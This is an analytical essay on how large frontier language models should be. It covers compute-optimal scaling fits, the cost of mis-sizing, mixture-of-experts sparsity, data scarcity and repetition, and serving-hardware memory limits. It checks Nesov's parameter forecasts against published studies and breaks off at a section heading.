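Most people skip the constants and assume a ratio r of tokens to parameters, as Nesov did for Claude Opus. The number of parameters is then N = √(C / 6r), where C is the training compute in operations. At 10²⁶ operations, a ratio of 20 gives about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 40 gives about 645 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens.

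At 20 tokens per parameter, the best size is 91 billion parameters for a training budget of 10²⁴ operations and about 9 trillion for 10²⁸, so the method doesn't give a single best size for all language models. Gopher's size would have been right for a budget of about 10²⁵ operations, 17 times what its developers used.

### Later fits and what moves the ratio

Meta ran its own study for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations and again fitting a parabola at each budget. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53 and the best size as C^0.47, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises slowly with the budget. Extended to the real budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta built the model with 405 billion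 parameters.

The table compares the fits at 10²⁶ operations. Each size is calculated from the constants or reference points that the study published. The first row uses a fit beyond the point where its authors expected it to fail.

| Fit | Best size grows as | Best size at 10²⁶ operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | C^0.73 | 35 trillion | 0.01 |
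| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest training curve | C^0.50 | 890 billion | 21 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, nine U-shaped curves | C^0.49 | 800 billion | 26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula as first fitted | C^0.46 | 420 billion | 93 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, formula refitted | C^0.51 | 1.0 trillion | 16 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | C^0.47 | 600 billion | 45 |

Without the first row and the faulty fit, the estimates range from 600 billion to 1 trillion parameters. That is fairly good agreement for estimates extrapolated from models at least 35 times smaller. The teams used different text, tokenizers and training settings, which probably explains the remaining spread.

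The type of text used for training can greatly change the best model size. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 models trained on program code and got exponents of 0.485 for size and 0.298 for data. These imply that the best size grows only as C^0.38, and the fitted constants give about 130 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had also tested code, using only four compute budgets, and found that the best size grows as C^0.53. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a model trained heavily on code is an open question. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

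The token is also an awkward unit for measuring training data, because the amount of text in a token varies. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models with average token lengths set between 1 and 12 bytes of text, and another 320 with conventional tokens. For a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the best amount of text stayed nearly constant at about 60 bytes per parameter. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore falls as tokens get longer, and is not fixed at 20.

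Sixty bytes is about 13 of Llama 3's tokens, which average 4.57 bytes in English, or about 10 tokens in a newer scheme that allows tokens to span several words. A developer who changes the tokens and keeps the old ratio will therefore miss the optimum slightly. But token length can't explain why Meta's ratio is higher than Chinchilla's, because Llama 3's tokens are longer than Llama 2's, and longer tokens should lower the ratio.

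The formula also leaves out batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose their batch sizes by rules of thumb. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaced the data penalty with two penalties, one for small batches and one for few adjustments. Fitted to 246 runs, this version gives a best batch size that grows roughly as D^0.57 and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For 18 trillion training tokens, that would be about 21 million tokens per batch.

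At the best batch size, Schaipp's formula reduces to the 2022 formula. Developers can therefore choose model size and batch size separately, and a study that uses the best batch size doesn't need to account for it. But this result assumes that model size doesn't affect the two new penalties. Schaipp also found quite different constants for model size in a second set of runs, perhaps because the training settings differed.

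*Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a more radical revision, the Farseer law. It lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model, which the 2022 formula does not allow, and needs nine constants instead of five. The paper reports a much better fit and better predictions for larger runs. On the code models the improvement was modest, with an average error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03.

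The two laws differ most at very large scales. *Scaling Laws for Code* notes that loss under Farseer eventually falls to zero, whereas the older formula levels off at about 0.2 for code, and takes this as a hint that scaling may have no ceiling. This is weak evidence, because Farseer has no constant term, so any fit in which larger models do better will head towards zero. Text and code are also partly unpredictable, so no model can predict every next token with certainty. Schaipp's fit to one data set also had a floor near zero, which Schaipp treated as a flaw.

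### The distance from experiment to frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues' nine curves stop at 3 × 10²¹ operations. A budget of 10²⁶ is about 33,000 times larger, and the corresponding model, with 910 billion parameters, is 57 times the size of their largest. Meta's experiments went up to 10²² operations, and Llama 3's training budget was 3,800 times larger. Epoch AI's outside estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is more than 90,000 times that of Meta's largest experiment. The leading companies have presumably run bigger studies, but they haven't published them.

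There are some tests of the long extrapolations. Chinchilla was trained with nearly 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets, and it beat Gopher as predicted. But the comparison involved only two models, and the Chinchilla paper notes that there were no tests at intermediate scales. The result shows that 70 billion parameters were better than 280 billion at that budget, but not whether 70 billion were better than 50 billion or 100 billion.

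Meta used its small models to forecast Llama 3's score on a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This supports the view that performance keeps improving as predicted. It is again weak evidence about the best size, because Meta trained only one model with that budget. None of these studies traced a U-shaped curve near the frontier.

The line might also bend, since Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results and warned that they could be overestimating the best size for large budgets. Later slopes for ordinary text are 0.47 from Meta, 0.51 from the refit and about 0.52 from the tokenization study. These fall on both sides of one half, so it's unclear which way the line bends. Even a drop in slope from 0.50 to 0.45 beyond the nine budgets would lower the best size at 10²⁶ operations from 910 billion parameters to about 540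 billion.

### What it costs to miss

An error of that size would raise the loss only slightly, because the bottom of the U is nearly flat. Suppose that both exponents in the loss formula are 0.31, the average of the two values from 2022. The two penalties are then equal at the best size. A model twice that size has its size penalty multiplied by 2^−0.31, or 0.807. It trains on half as many tokens, so its data penalty is multiplied by 2^0.31, or 1.240. The average of the two multipliers is 1.023, so the part of the loss that training can reduce is only 2.3 per cent higher than at the best size. A model half the best size has the same loss, because the two multipliers are swapped.

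When a developer always picks the best size, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls as C^−0.155. Removing a 2.3 per cent excess in that loss takes 1.023^(1/0.155), or 1.16, times the compute. The badly sized model therefore used 16 per cent more compute than a well-sized one would have needed to reach the same loss.

For a model ten times too large or too small, the multipliers are 0.490 and 2.042, which average 1.266. The same conversion turns this average into 4.6 times the compute. The second column below repeats the calculation with the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues. Where the results for a model that is too large and one that is too small differ, the column shows the one that requires more compute.

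| Size wrong by a factor of | Compute used, relative to the best size (both exponents 0.31) | The same, with the refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The 2020 study reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. A developer could train a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size with no more than 20 per cent extra compute. The study gave reasons to depart from it: a smaller model is cheaper to use, and one 2.2 times the best size needs 45 per cent fewer training steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner.

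In this formula, missing the best size by a given factor wastes the same share of compute at every budget, but it raises the loss by less as budgets grow. With the refitted constants, a model twice the best size has a loss about 0.015 higher at 10²¹ operations and 0.002 higher at 10²⁶. Meta saw its curves of loss against model size flatten in this way, and said this was why it felt free to choose 405 billion parameters instead of 402 billion.

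This flatness makes several of the disputes above less important than they look. Choosing 20 tokens per parameter when 40 is right, or the reverse, wastes about 4 per cent of the compute. Even ignoring the bend that would lower the best size from 910 to 540 billion parameters would waste only about 9 per cent. Training Gopher at four times the best size was a more serious mistake, because it took about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary.

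A developer can therefore halve or double a model's size with less than a fifth more training compute, and may do so for reasons unrelated to training loss, such as the price of using the model or the memory of the chips that will run it. This also limits what outsiders can infer from a model's size. If a company with 10²⁶ operations trained a dense model of 450 billion parameters, it might have aimed for the best size using a fit like Meta's, or it might have started from 910 billion and halved it to save money on use. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the size alone. They could infer much more from a model of 90 billion parameters, because the company would have given up the benefit of more than three-quarters of its training compute to make it that small.

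## How sparse designs and scarce data move the optimum

The usual 20 or 40 tokens per parameter come from dense models trained on each piece of text only once. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts, and developers may soon want more text than exists. Sparse designs lower the optimal number of active parameters and raise the optimal total. Scarce data pushes the optimal number of active parameters back up and makes very high sparsity less attractive.

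### Routing makes total size a separate choice

The router in each layer is a small grid of numbers with one column per expert. Multiplying a token's current representation by this grid gives every expert a score. The layer then adds up the outputs of the few highest-scoring experts, weighted by those scores. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, usually with a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts.

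Compute depends on active parameters, so a developer can double the number of experts and hardly change the compute per token, as long as each token still activates the same small number of them. The added experts give the model more room to store what it learns.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) measured how much models gain from adding parameters without using them all on each token, using a multi-trillion-token collection of English text. Pope cites one of its comparisons, in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse model needed about 3.5 times less compute per token, but it had to store many times more parameters than it used. Pope considered the gain modest for so many extra parameters, but still worthwhile where memory allows.

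The 2022 paper also found that the gain from sparsity shrank as models grew, which would have made it a poor choice for frontier models. Ludziejewski and colleagues disputed this in 2024. They attributed the shrinking gain partly to the fixed number of training tokens and fixed expert size. When they varied both, sparse models outperformed dense ones at every compute budget.

### What sparsity saves

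Abnar, Shah and colleagues ran the most useful study for estimating model sizes, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). They trained mixture-of-experts models on five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, and varied the share of idle experts from zero to 98 per cent. At each level of sparsity, loss fell and then rose as model size increased. With more idle experts, the minimum loss was lower, the best total size was larger and the best active size was smaller.

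A smaller active size also raises the best number of tokens per active parameter. On the same budget, a model with half the active parameters can train on twice as many tokens, which makes the ratio four times as high.

Nesov's size forecasts depend on numbers from this study. Nesov reads its graphs as showing that a model with a sparsity ratio of 8 needs a third of the compute to match a dense model, and one with a ratio of 30 needs a sixth. The best number of tokens per active parameter is then three and six times as high as for a dense model. Starting from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found for Llama 3, this gives 120 at a ratio of 8 and 240 at a ratio of 30.

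Abnar and colleagues do not state any of these multiples, but the loss formula they fitted allows a rough check. With N for total parameters, D for training tokens and s for the share of experts that are active, it is

L = 0.94 + 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.46 × s^0.167 + 17.3/(s^0.160 × N^0.160)

At 10²⁰ operations, the lowest loss this formula gives for a dense model is 2.59. A model with one in eight experts active reaches about 2.4 on the same budget, and a dense model would need 3.3 to 4.3 times the compute to match it. To match a model with one in thirty active, it would need 6.2 to 8.4 times the compute. The low end of each range assumes one active expert per layer and counts the attention parameters, which every token uses. The high end treats the active share of experts as the active share of all parameters.

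So Nesov's estimated savings of three and six times look reasonable, or even slightly low, but Nesov's estimated rise in tokens per active parameter looks too steep. The formula puts the best ratio at about 41 for the dense model, 83 to 93 with one expert in eight active, and 107 to 124 with one in thirty. The ratio for the sparsest model is therefore at most about three times the dense value, compared with six times in Nesov's estimate.

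The formula is not precise, however. It explained 99 per cent of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68 per cent in the runs Abnar and colleagues held back as a test, in which 98 per cent of experts were idle. Nesov also applies the multiples to a budget of 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 20 million times the largest budget in those experiments.

### Whether there is a best sparsity

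Nobody has found a best sparsity when total parameters are unlimited. Abnar and colleagues found that loss was still falling at the highest sparsity they tried, with about the same slope at all five budgets. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to new training runs and found the same pattern.

Nesov remarked that the trend seems to imply an infinite saving at infinite sparsity, if data is unlimited. A commenter on the forecast replied that this is trivial, because with endless data a developer could build a giant lookup table from questions to answers, which takes almost no computation to use. The same holds for any learning method, so we can't learn anything about real networks from the limit. The objection is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend indefinitely, but it doesn't invalidate the measured gains. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with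 ratios just above 30, are within the range of sparsity tested.

A best sparsity does appear once the total is fixed. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, making more of them idle leaves fewer to process each token but allows more training tokens for the same compute. Abnar and colleagues found that the best share of idle experts rises with total size. Below about 500 million parameters, a fully dense model was best at most budgets. For a given total, a larger training budget generally lowered the best sparsity, because the developer could afford to use more of the parameters on every token. (One line in the paper's discussion has this the other way round, but the analysis and the appendix agree on a decrease.)

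Nesov argues that Chinese developers of open-weight models design for serving hardware that holds about a trillion parameters, and that a model of that size would be better with more active parameters. On this view, their models have high ratios of total to active parameters because the developers are short of compute for training and running them. The ratios therefore aren't evidence that 30 is best for a company with more compute.

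Pretraining loss may also overstate the ability of sparse models. In the experiments by Abnar and colleagues, loss predicted scores on language understanding and general knowledge equally well at every sparsity, but on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind dense models of the same total size. The memorization result fits the finding from Li's quiz that recall of obscure facts follows total parameters.

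Longer reasoning may make up some of the difference. Abnar and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to several dense models and one mixture-of-experts model, and controlled the length of the answers. Accuracy rose with length in all of them, and the sparse model gained more from each extra word than its active size would predict. The test included only one sparse model, so the result is suggestive at best.

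### What a repeated token is worth

The case for sparsity so far assumes unlimited fresh text. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the supply of high-quality human text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the amount used for pretraining has roughly quadrupled each year. A developer who runs short can train on the same text several times.

Muennighoff and colleagues made the standard study of repetition in 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and they described the decline with a formula for "effective" tokens. With U for unique tokens, R for extra passes after the first, and h for a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value,

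effective tokens = U × (1 + h × (1 − e^(−R/h)))

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fits this formula to its own training runs and gets an h of about 7.75. With that value, one extra pass over the data is worth 0.94 of a pass over fresh data, three are worth 2.5, and fifteen are worth only 6.6. The total can't exceed 7.75, however many passes are added.

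The weakness of this formula is that repetition can become useless in it but never harmful. Real models overfit: they start to memorize the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that larger models overfitted sooner. They went back to the ordinary loss formula, counted repeated tokens as fresh, and added a penalty:

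penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. Among runs with more than one pass over the data, this version explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 per cent for effective tokens.

The two formulas also led to opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using extra compute for smaller models and more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the 2023 study's baseline. Its constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71 per cent of the variation in Muennighoff's own single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99 per cent, and with them the 2023 formula also supported using larger models.

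Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that each formula predicted would be best. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error that falls as loss falls. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the ordinary formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, and that model's perplexity was 20.4. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, with a perplexity of 19.3. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, with a perplexity of 17.7. The largest model also did best in the two other settings they tried.

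### How far the training recipe changes the answer

Larger models are recommended partly because of ordinary training settings. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes memorization harder. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times the usual strength, the overfitting penalty fell by about 70 per cent. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the recommended model went from 5 billion parameters and 2 passes over the data to 2.5 billion parameters and 4 passes. The smaller model did better, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 18.2.

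Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the best weight decay for scarce data can be ten times the usual value. When they used strong weight decay and combined several models, loss could keep falling as the models grew, even on a fixed amount of data. A shortage of text therefore doesn't by itself limit how large a model can usefully be.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) got a different answer without weight decay. Its main experiment used dense models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared each run on repeated data with runs of the same model on fresh data. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

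They then calculated that, with a fixed supply of text, model size and the number of passes should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. This keeps tokens per parameter at 16 to 24, close to the 25 that is best with fresh text. With 500 million unique tokens, loss reached its minimum at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that, more compute made the model worse at every combination of size and passes they studied. They note that even larger models trained for fewer passes might do better, and Lovelace and colleagues found their gains with such models.

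The number of useful passes also depends on whether the supply of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion unique tokens, the one with 127 million parameters improved for about 15 passes and the one with 2 billion parameters for about 4. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. A rule of thumb like "four passes are safe" therefore applies to a bigger model only if its supply of text grows too.

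### A worked shortfall

Nesov's forecast for 2028 shows what a shortage could do at the frontier. It assumes 2 × 10²⁸ operations of pretraining compute, a sparsity ratio of 30 and 240 tokens per active parameter. With unlimited text, the best active size is

N = √(2 × 10²⁸ / (6 × 240)) = 3.7 trillion

and the model needs about 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, perhaps half of them text, so the run would need about 4.5 times the supply.

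Nesov splits the factor of 4.5 evenly between more passes over the data and more active parameters, rather than filling the gap by repeating all the data 4.5 times. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the model grows to 7.9 trillion active parameters and trains on the 200 trillion tokens 2.1 times. Compute is unchanged, because 6 × 7.9 trillion × 420 trillion is again 2 × 10²⁸. With 30 total parameters for each active one, the model has about 240 trillion parameters, twice as many as it would need with unlimited data.

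Nesov says only that a May 2026 paper "vaguely" suggests the even split. This is probably the paper by Lovelace and colleagues. It contains no such rule, but we can test the split against its recommendations. The third column below shows the best model if repeated text were as good as fresh text, and the fourth applies Nesov's split to that model.

| Unique tokens | Operations | Repeats treated as fresh | Nesov's even split | Lovelace and colleagues' formula |
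|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million parameters, 12 passes | 970 million, 3.5 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 passes | 1.1 billion, 2.8 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 passes | 2.2 billion, 3.2 passes | 2.2 billion, 3 passes |

The split is nearly exact in the last row and makes the model somewhat too large in the other rows. It approximates this formula well, at least with ordinary weight decay.

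Nesov's rule fits Chai and Xiong's main result much less well. The rule says that the best size for a fixed supply of text grows as C^0.75, where C is training compute, but their fit gives about C^0.52. Their approach would give the 2028 model roughly 3.8 to 4.7 trillion active parameters, with about four passes over the data. However, a separate set of their runs, with a billion unique tokens, gave an exponent of 0.70, close to Nesov's. Experiments with small dense models therefore leave the forecast uncertain by about a factor of two, even if the budget and the supply of data are as assumed.

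When some of the training tokens are repeats, the model learns less from them, so it makes sense to spend more of the compute on parameters. This increase in the best model size is easier to defend than any particular estimate of how large it is, but even the cautious estimate is slightly above the best size for fresh data.

### Why scarce data weakens the case for high sparsity

Sparse models train best with more tokens per active parameter than dense models, so they run short of text sooner. The table applies Nesov's calculation to three sparsity ratios, with the same 2 × 10²⁸ operations and 200 trillion unique tokens.

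| Sparsity ratio | Best active size and tokens, unlimited data | Active size and passes after the split | Total parameters after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 9.1 trillion, 365 trillion tokens | 12.3 trillion, 1.4 passes | 12.3 trillion |
| 8 | 5.3 trillion, 630 trillion tokens | 9.4 trillion, 1.8 passes | 75 trillion |
| 30 | 3.7 trillion, 890 trillion tokens | 7.9 trillion, 2.1 passes | 240 trillion |

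With unlimited data, going from a dense model to a sparse one with a ratio of 30 cuts the active size by 59 per cent. With the data shortage, the cut is only 36 per cent, and the model also depends more on repeated text. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model's extra compute and sparsity would be worth 30 times the compute of the 2026 model if data were plentiful, but perhaps only 20 times with the shortage, though the second figure is a guess.

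The table is also sensitive to the multiples taken from Abnar and colleagues. If the best ratio at a sparsity of 30 is 120 tokens per active parameter, as their formula suggests, the active size after the split is 9.4 trillion parameters instead of 7.9 trillion.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that repeating data hurts sparse models more than dense ones. The study trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. Models of the same active size were trained on the same number of tokens, but the number of unique tokens varied. Sparse models were noticeably worse at 4 passes over the data, while dense models were only slightly worse at 8. Sparse models still outperformed dense ones at up to 16 passes but fell behind at 32.

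The damage from repeating data seems to depend on total rather than active parameters. In one comparison, a dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as sparse models with 158 million and 244 million in total, though the sparse models had only 80 million active. The choice of count matters a great deal for Nesov's 2028 model. Chai and Xiong's formula for the damage uses the same product as the penalty above, R × N/U. Setting N to the model's 7.9 trillion active parameters gives 0.0007 bits per byte of text, which is negligible. Setting it to the 240 trillion total parameters gives about 0.027, nearly three times the damage from four passes in an ordinary compute-optimal run. The formula comes from small dense models, so neither value is a forecast.

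Jha and colleagues' own runs are somewhat more reassuring. Nesov's model would have about 0.85 unique tokens per total parameter. A sparse model in those runs, with 244 million total parameters, had nearly the same ratio and still beat the dense model after 8 passes over its data. The 2028 model would make only 2.1 passes. High sparsity would probably still help with that much repetition, but by less than experiments with fresh data suggest.

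Researchers only partly understand why sparse models memorize more. Jha and colleagues found that routers settle early. A tenth of the way through training, 60 per cent of test tokens already went to the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95 per cent did. Each expert therefore keeps receiving the same small share of the text. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced overfitting without making the routing less stable. Jha and colleagues concluded that what each expert learns matters more than which tokens it receives.

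Strong dropout-like methods let sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes over the same text, though none matched training on entirely fresh text. Weight decay made no measurable difference in these runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lovelace and colleagues, who saw their large effect at a strength of 1.0, while Jha and colleagues tested only up to 0.4.

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that repeated text loses value more slowly in sparse models than in dense ones. With fixed data, loss was lowest when about half the parameters were set to zero. But they studied a different kind of sparsity. Their method removes individual connections and grows new ones throughout training, so the model never holds more than its active parameters. A mixture of experts keeps all of its idle experts, which can be used to memorize text. The 50 per cent figure therefore doesn't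 indicate the best number of experts.

### Whether developers can find more data

The main objection is that the data shortage may not arrive. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much data they have. A commenter on Nesov's forecast suggested that images, audio, video and code collected from users could make their collections very large. If the supply were 400 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, the 2028 model would need 5.6 trillion active parameters instead of 7.9 trillion, and at 900 trillion tokens there would be no shortage.

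Nesov's 200 trillion already includes a large share of data other than text, so adding multimodal data on top would count some of it twice. It is also uncertain how well a video token replaces a text token. Jha and colleagues found that mixing fresh web text with repeated academic papers reduced the harm from repetition, but mixing it with repeated program code, which resembles web text less, did not. Their experiment involved no video, but it suggests that fresh data helps most when it is similar to the data that has run out.

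The amount of unique data also depends on how strictly the developer filters it. DCLM-Pool, a public collection of web pages, has 280 trillion raw tokens, more than the entire supply Nesov assumes. The usual filter keeps 2.4 per cent, or about 7 trillion. In a test with small models, Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the filtered part, and they expect the best choice to lie somewhere in between. Fang and colleagues reported in 2025 that ten passes over a strictly filtered set can beat one pass over a set ten times as large. A developer who runs short of data can therefore filter slightly less strictly before repeating the best text many times.

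Synthetic text could fill the gap with little compute. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, a model with 1 trillion active parameters could write the missing 700 trillion tokens in 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 7 per cent of the 2028 training budget. It is much less certain that the new model would learn as much from those tokens as from human text. None of the repetition experiments described here used synthetic text, so they don't measure how much a synthetic token is worth relative to a fresh one. If it were worth half as much, the 700 trillion tokens would raise the effective supply to 550 trillion, and by Nesov's rule the best active size would fall to about 4.8 trillion parameters.

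## How the memory of serving hardware limits total size

Nesov forecasts a model with 240 trillion parameters in 2028. A developer who trains a model that large must then run it for customers, and the chips can't produce text faster than they can read the model from memory. This sets a rough upper limit on total parameters for each generation of hardware. Nesov estimates that the limit left developers little room in 2024, but that the largest models of 2026 are well below it.

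### Producing one token

To produce a token, the chips run one pass through the model's layers. At each layer they read the parameters from HBM and multiply them by the numbers that represent the latest token. They also read that layer's part of the KV cache. The processors have too little memory of their own to keep the model between passes, so the next token requires the same reading again. A pass therefore takes at least

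time = bytes read / memory bandwidth

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second.

Providers make this affordable by batching many conversations into the same pass through the model. The hardware then reads the parameters once for the whole batch, but it still has to read each conversation's KV cache separately.

A single conversation uses only a few experts per layer, but a large batch uses nearly all of them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that a batch of b conversations uses a share 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts, if one expert in s is active and the router spreads tokens evenly. With one expert in 32 active, 100 conversations use 96 per cent of them. For large batches, the time to read the weights from memory therefore depends on total rather than active parameters.

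Pope set out both costs in a blackboard lecture for Patel:

compute time = B × active parameters / multiplications per second

memory time = (bytes of all parameters + B × bytes of one KV cache) / bandwidth

B is the number of conversations in the batch. A pass takes at least as long as the larger of the two times. The model leaves out network delays and the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another.

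In a small batch, the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory. In a very large one, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so each user waits longer without any further saving. If the KV cache is ignored, the two times are equal when

B = (multiplications per second × bytes per parameter / bandwidth) × (total parameters / active parameters)

The first bracket depends only on the chip, and Pope put it at about 300 for most recent ones. Nesov's figures give 312 for Nvidia's GB200 and about 400 for its successor, Rubin. The balancing batch is therefore about 300 times the sparsity ratio. At a ratio of 8, that is 2,400 conversations, though Pope said providers usually run two or three times as many because real systems are less efficient than the formula assumes. At a ratio of 33, like that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is about 10,000. So a provider needs more simultaneous users to run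 a sparser model efficiently, but not to run a larger one with the same ratio.

Suppose a GB200 rack serves a model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Nesov estimates for 2026, stored at four bits each, with a ratio of total to active parameters of 8. The rack's 72 chips can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the 5 terabytes of parameters takes 8.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 2,400 conversations takes about 8 milliseconds and overlaps with the reading. If each conversation has a KV cache of 1 gigabyte, reading the caches adds 4.2 milliseconds. Generating one token for every conversation then takes about 13 milliseconds, so each user gets up to 78 tokens per second.

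### Why experts should share a rack

A rack can read that fast only because all 72 chips read their own part of the model at the same time. In a mixture of experts, the provider usually puts different experts on different chips. Any chip may have to send a token to any other, and the destination isn't determined until the router chooses an expert. In Nvidia's racks, every chip connects to a set of central switches, so it can reach any other chip in two hops.

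The links between racks are typically about eight times slower than those within a rack. If a provider spreads one layer's experts evenly over two racks, half of the traffic has to use the slower links, which takes four times as long as sending all of it within one rack. This happens twice in every layer, once to send tokens to their experts and once to collect the results. Pope therefore said that one rack limits how large a layer of experts can be.

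A pipeline avoids most of this traffic, because each rack holds whole layers and passes a token on only after finishing them. Pope compared the time spent on traffic inside a rack with the time spent on traffic between racks:

ratio = 1/8 × 2 × active experts × layers per rack

With 8 active experts and 10 layers per rack, the ratio is 20, so sending tokens to the next rack adds little traffic. Each crossing also adds a delay, which Pope guessed is a few milliseconds, though his guess could be off by a factor of ten.

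The racks in a pipeline work on a given token in turn, so adding racks provides more memory for the model but doesn't shorten the time needed to read its parameters. Serving the same 10-trillion-parameter model from a pipeline of eight-chip H100 servers would take about 190 milliseconds per pass just to read the parameters, more than 20 times as long as on the GB200 rack. Pope qualified the rule that scale-up size limits total parameters because a pipeline can add memory without making each pass faster.

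Pipelining doesn't reduce the KV cache memory each rack needs either. With four racks, each holds a quarter of the layers and therefore a quarter of each conversation's cache. But keeping all four busy takes four batches at once, so each rack stores parts of four times as many caches and uses the same total memory for them.

### A ceiling for each generation of hardware

Nesov turned this reasoning into an upper limit on model size. He started from a target of 80 tokens per second for each user and assumed that the system predicts several tokens at once and checks the guesses in a single pass, which triples output speed. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds.

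Suppose that parameters fill half of the HBM and KV caches fill the rest. Let T be the time a system needs to read all its HBM, and n the number of systems in the pipeline. Each system spends T/2 reading parameters, so the whole pipeline spends nT/2. Only one of the n batches is at a given system at any moment, so the system reads one nth of its caches. Over the whole pipeline, that adds another T/2. The limit is therefore

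(n + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 ms, or n + 1 ≤ 75 ms / T

For GB200, T is 24 milliseconds and 75/24 is 3.1, so the pipeline can have two racks. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of HBM, so two have about 28 terabytes, and half of that is 14 terabytes. At half a byte per parameter, 14 terabytes holds about 28 trillion parameters. With the rack's exact memory, the figure is 27.6 trillion, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

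The table shows the same calculation for other Nvidia systems. The last column gives the total size implied by Nesov's estimate of each year's training compute, assuming a sparsity ratio of 8 through 2027 and 30 in 2028.

| System and year | HBM per system | Time to read it | Systems in pipeline | Ceiling, trillions of parameters | Size training compute calls for, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
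| H100 server, 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| H200 server, 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GB200 rack, 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 | 7.2 |
| GB300 rack, 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Rubin rack, 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 | 30 |
| Rubin Ultra rack, 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 | 240 |

Erdil's bandwidth figure implies a slightly longer reading time for the H100 (24 milliseconds), as does Pope's for Rubin (about 15 milliseconds), but the numbers of systems stay the same.

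The drops in the ceiling from H100 to H200 and from GB200 to GB300 are misleading. By Nesov's figures, the GB300 reads memory as fast as the GB200 and has more of it. Its calculated ceiling is lower only because the calculation fills half of the extra memory with caches and then counts the time to read them. A provider could leave some of that memory empty and do at least as well as with a GB200.

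### The tightest year

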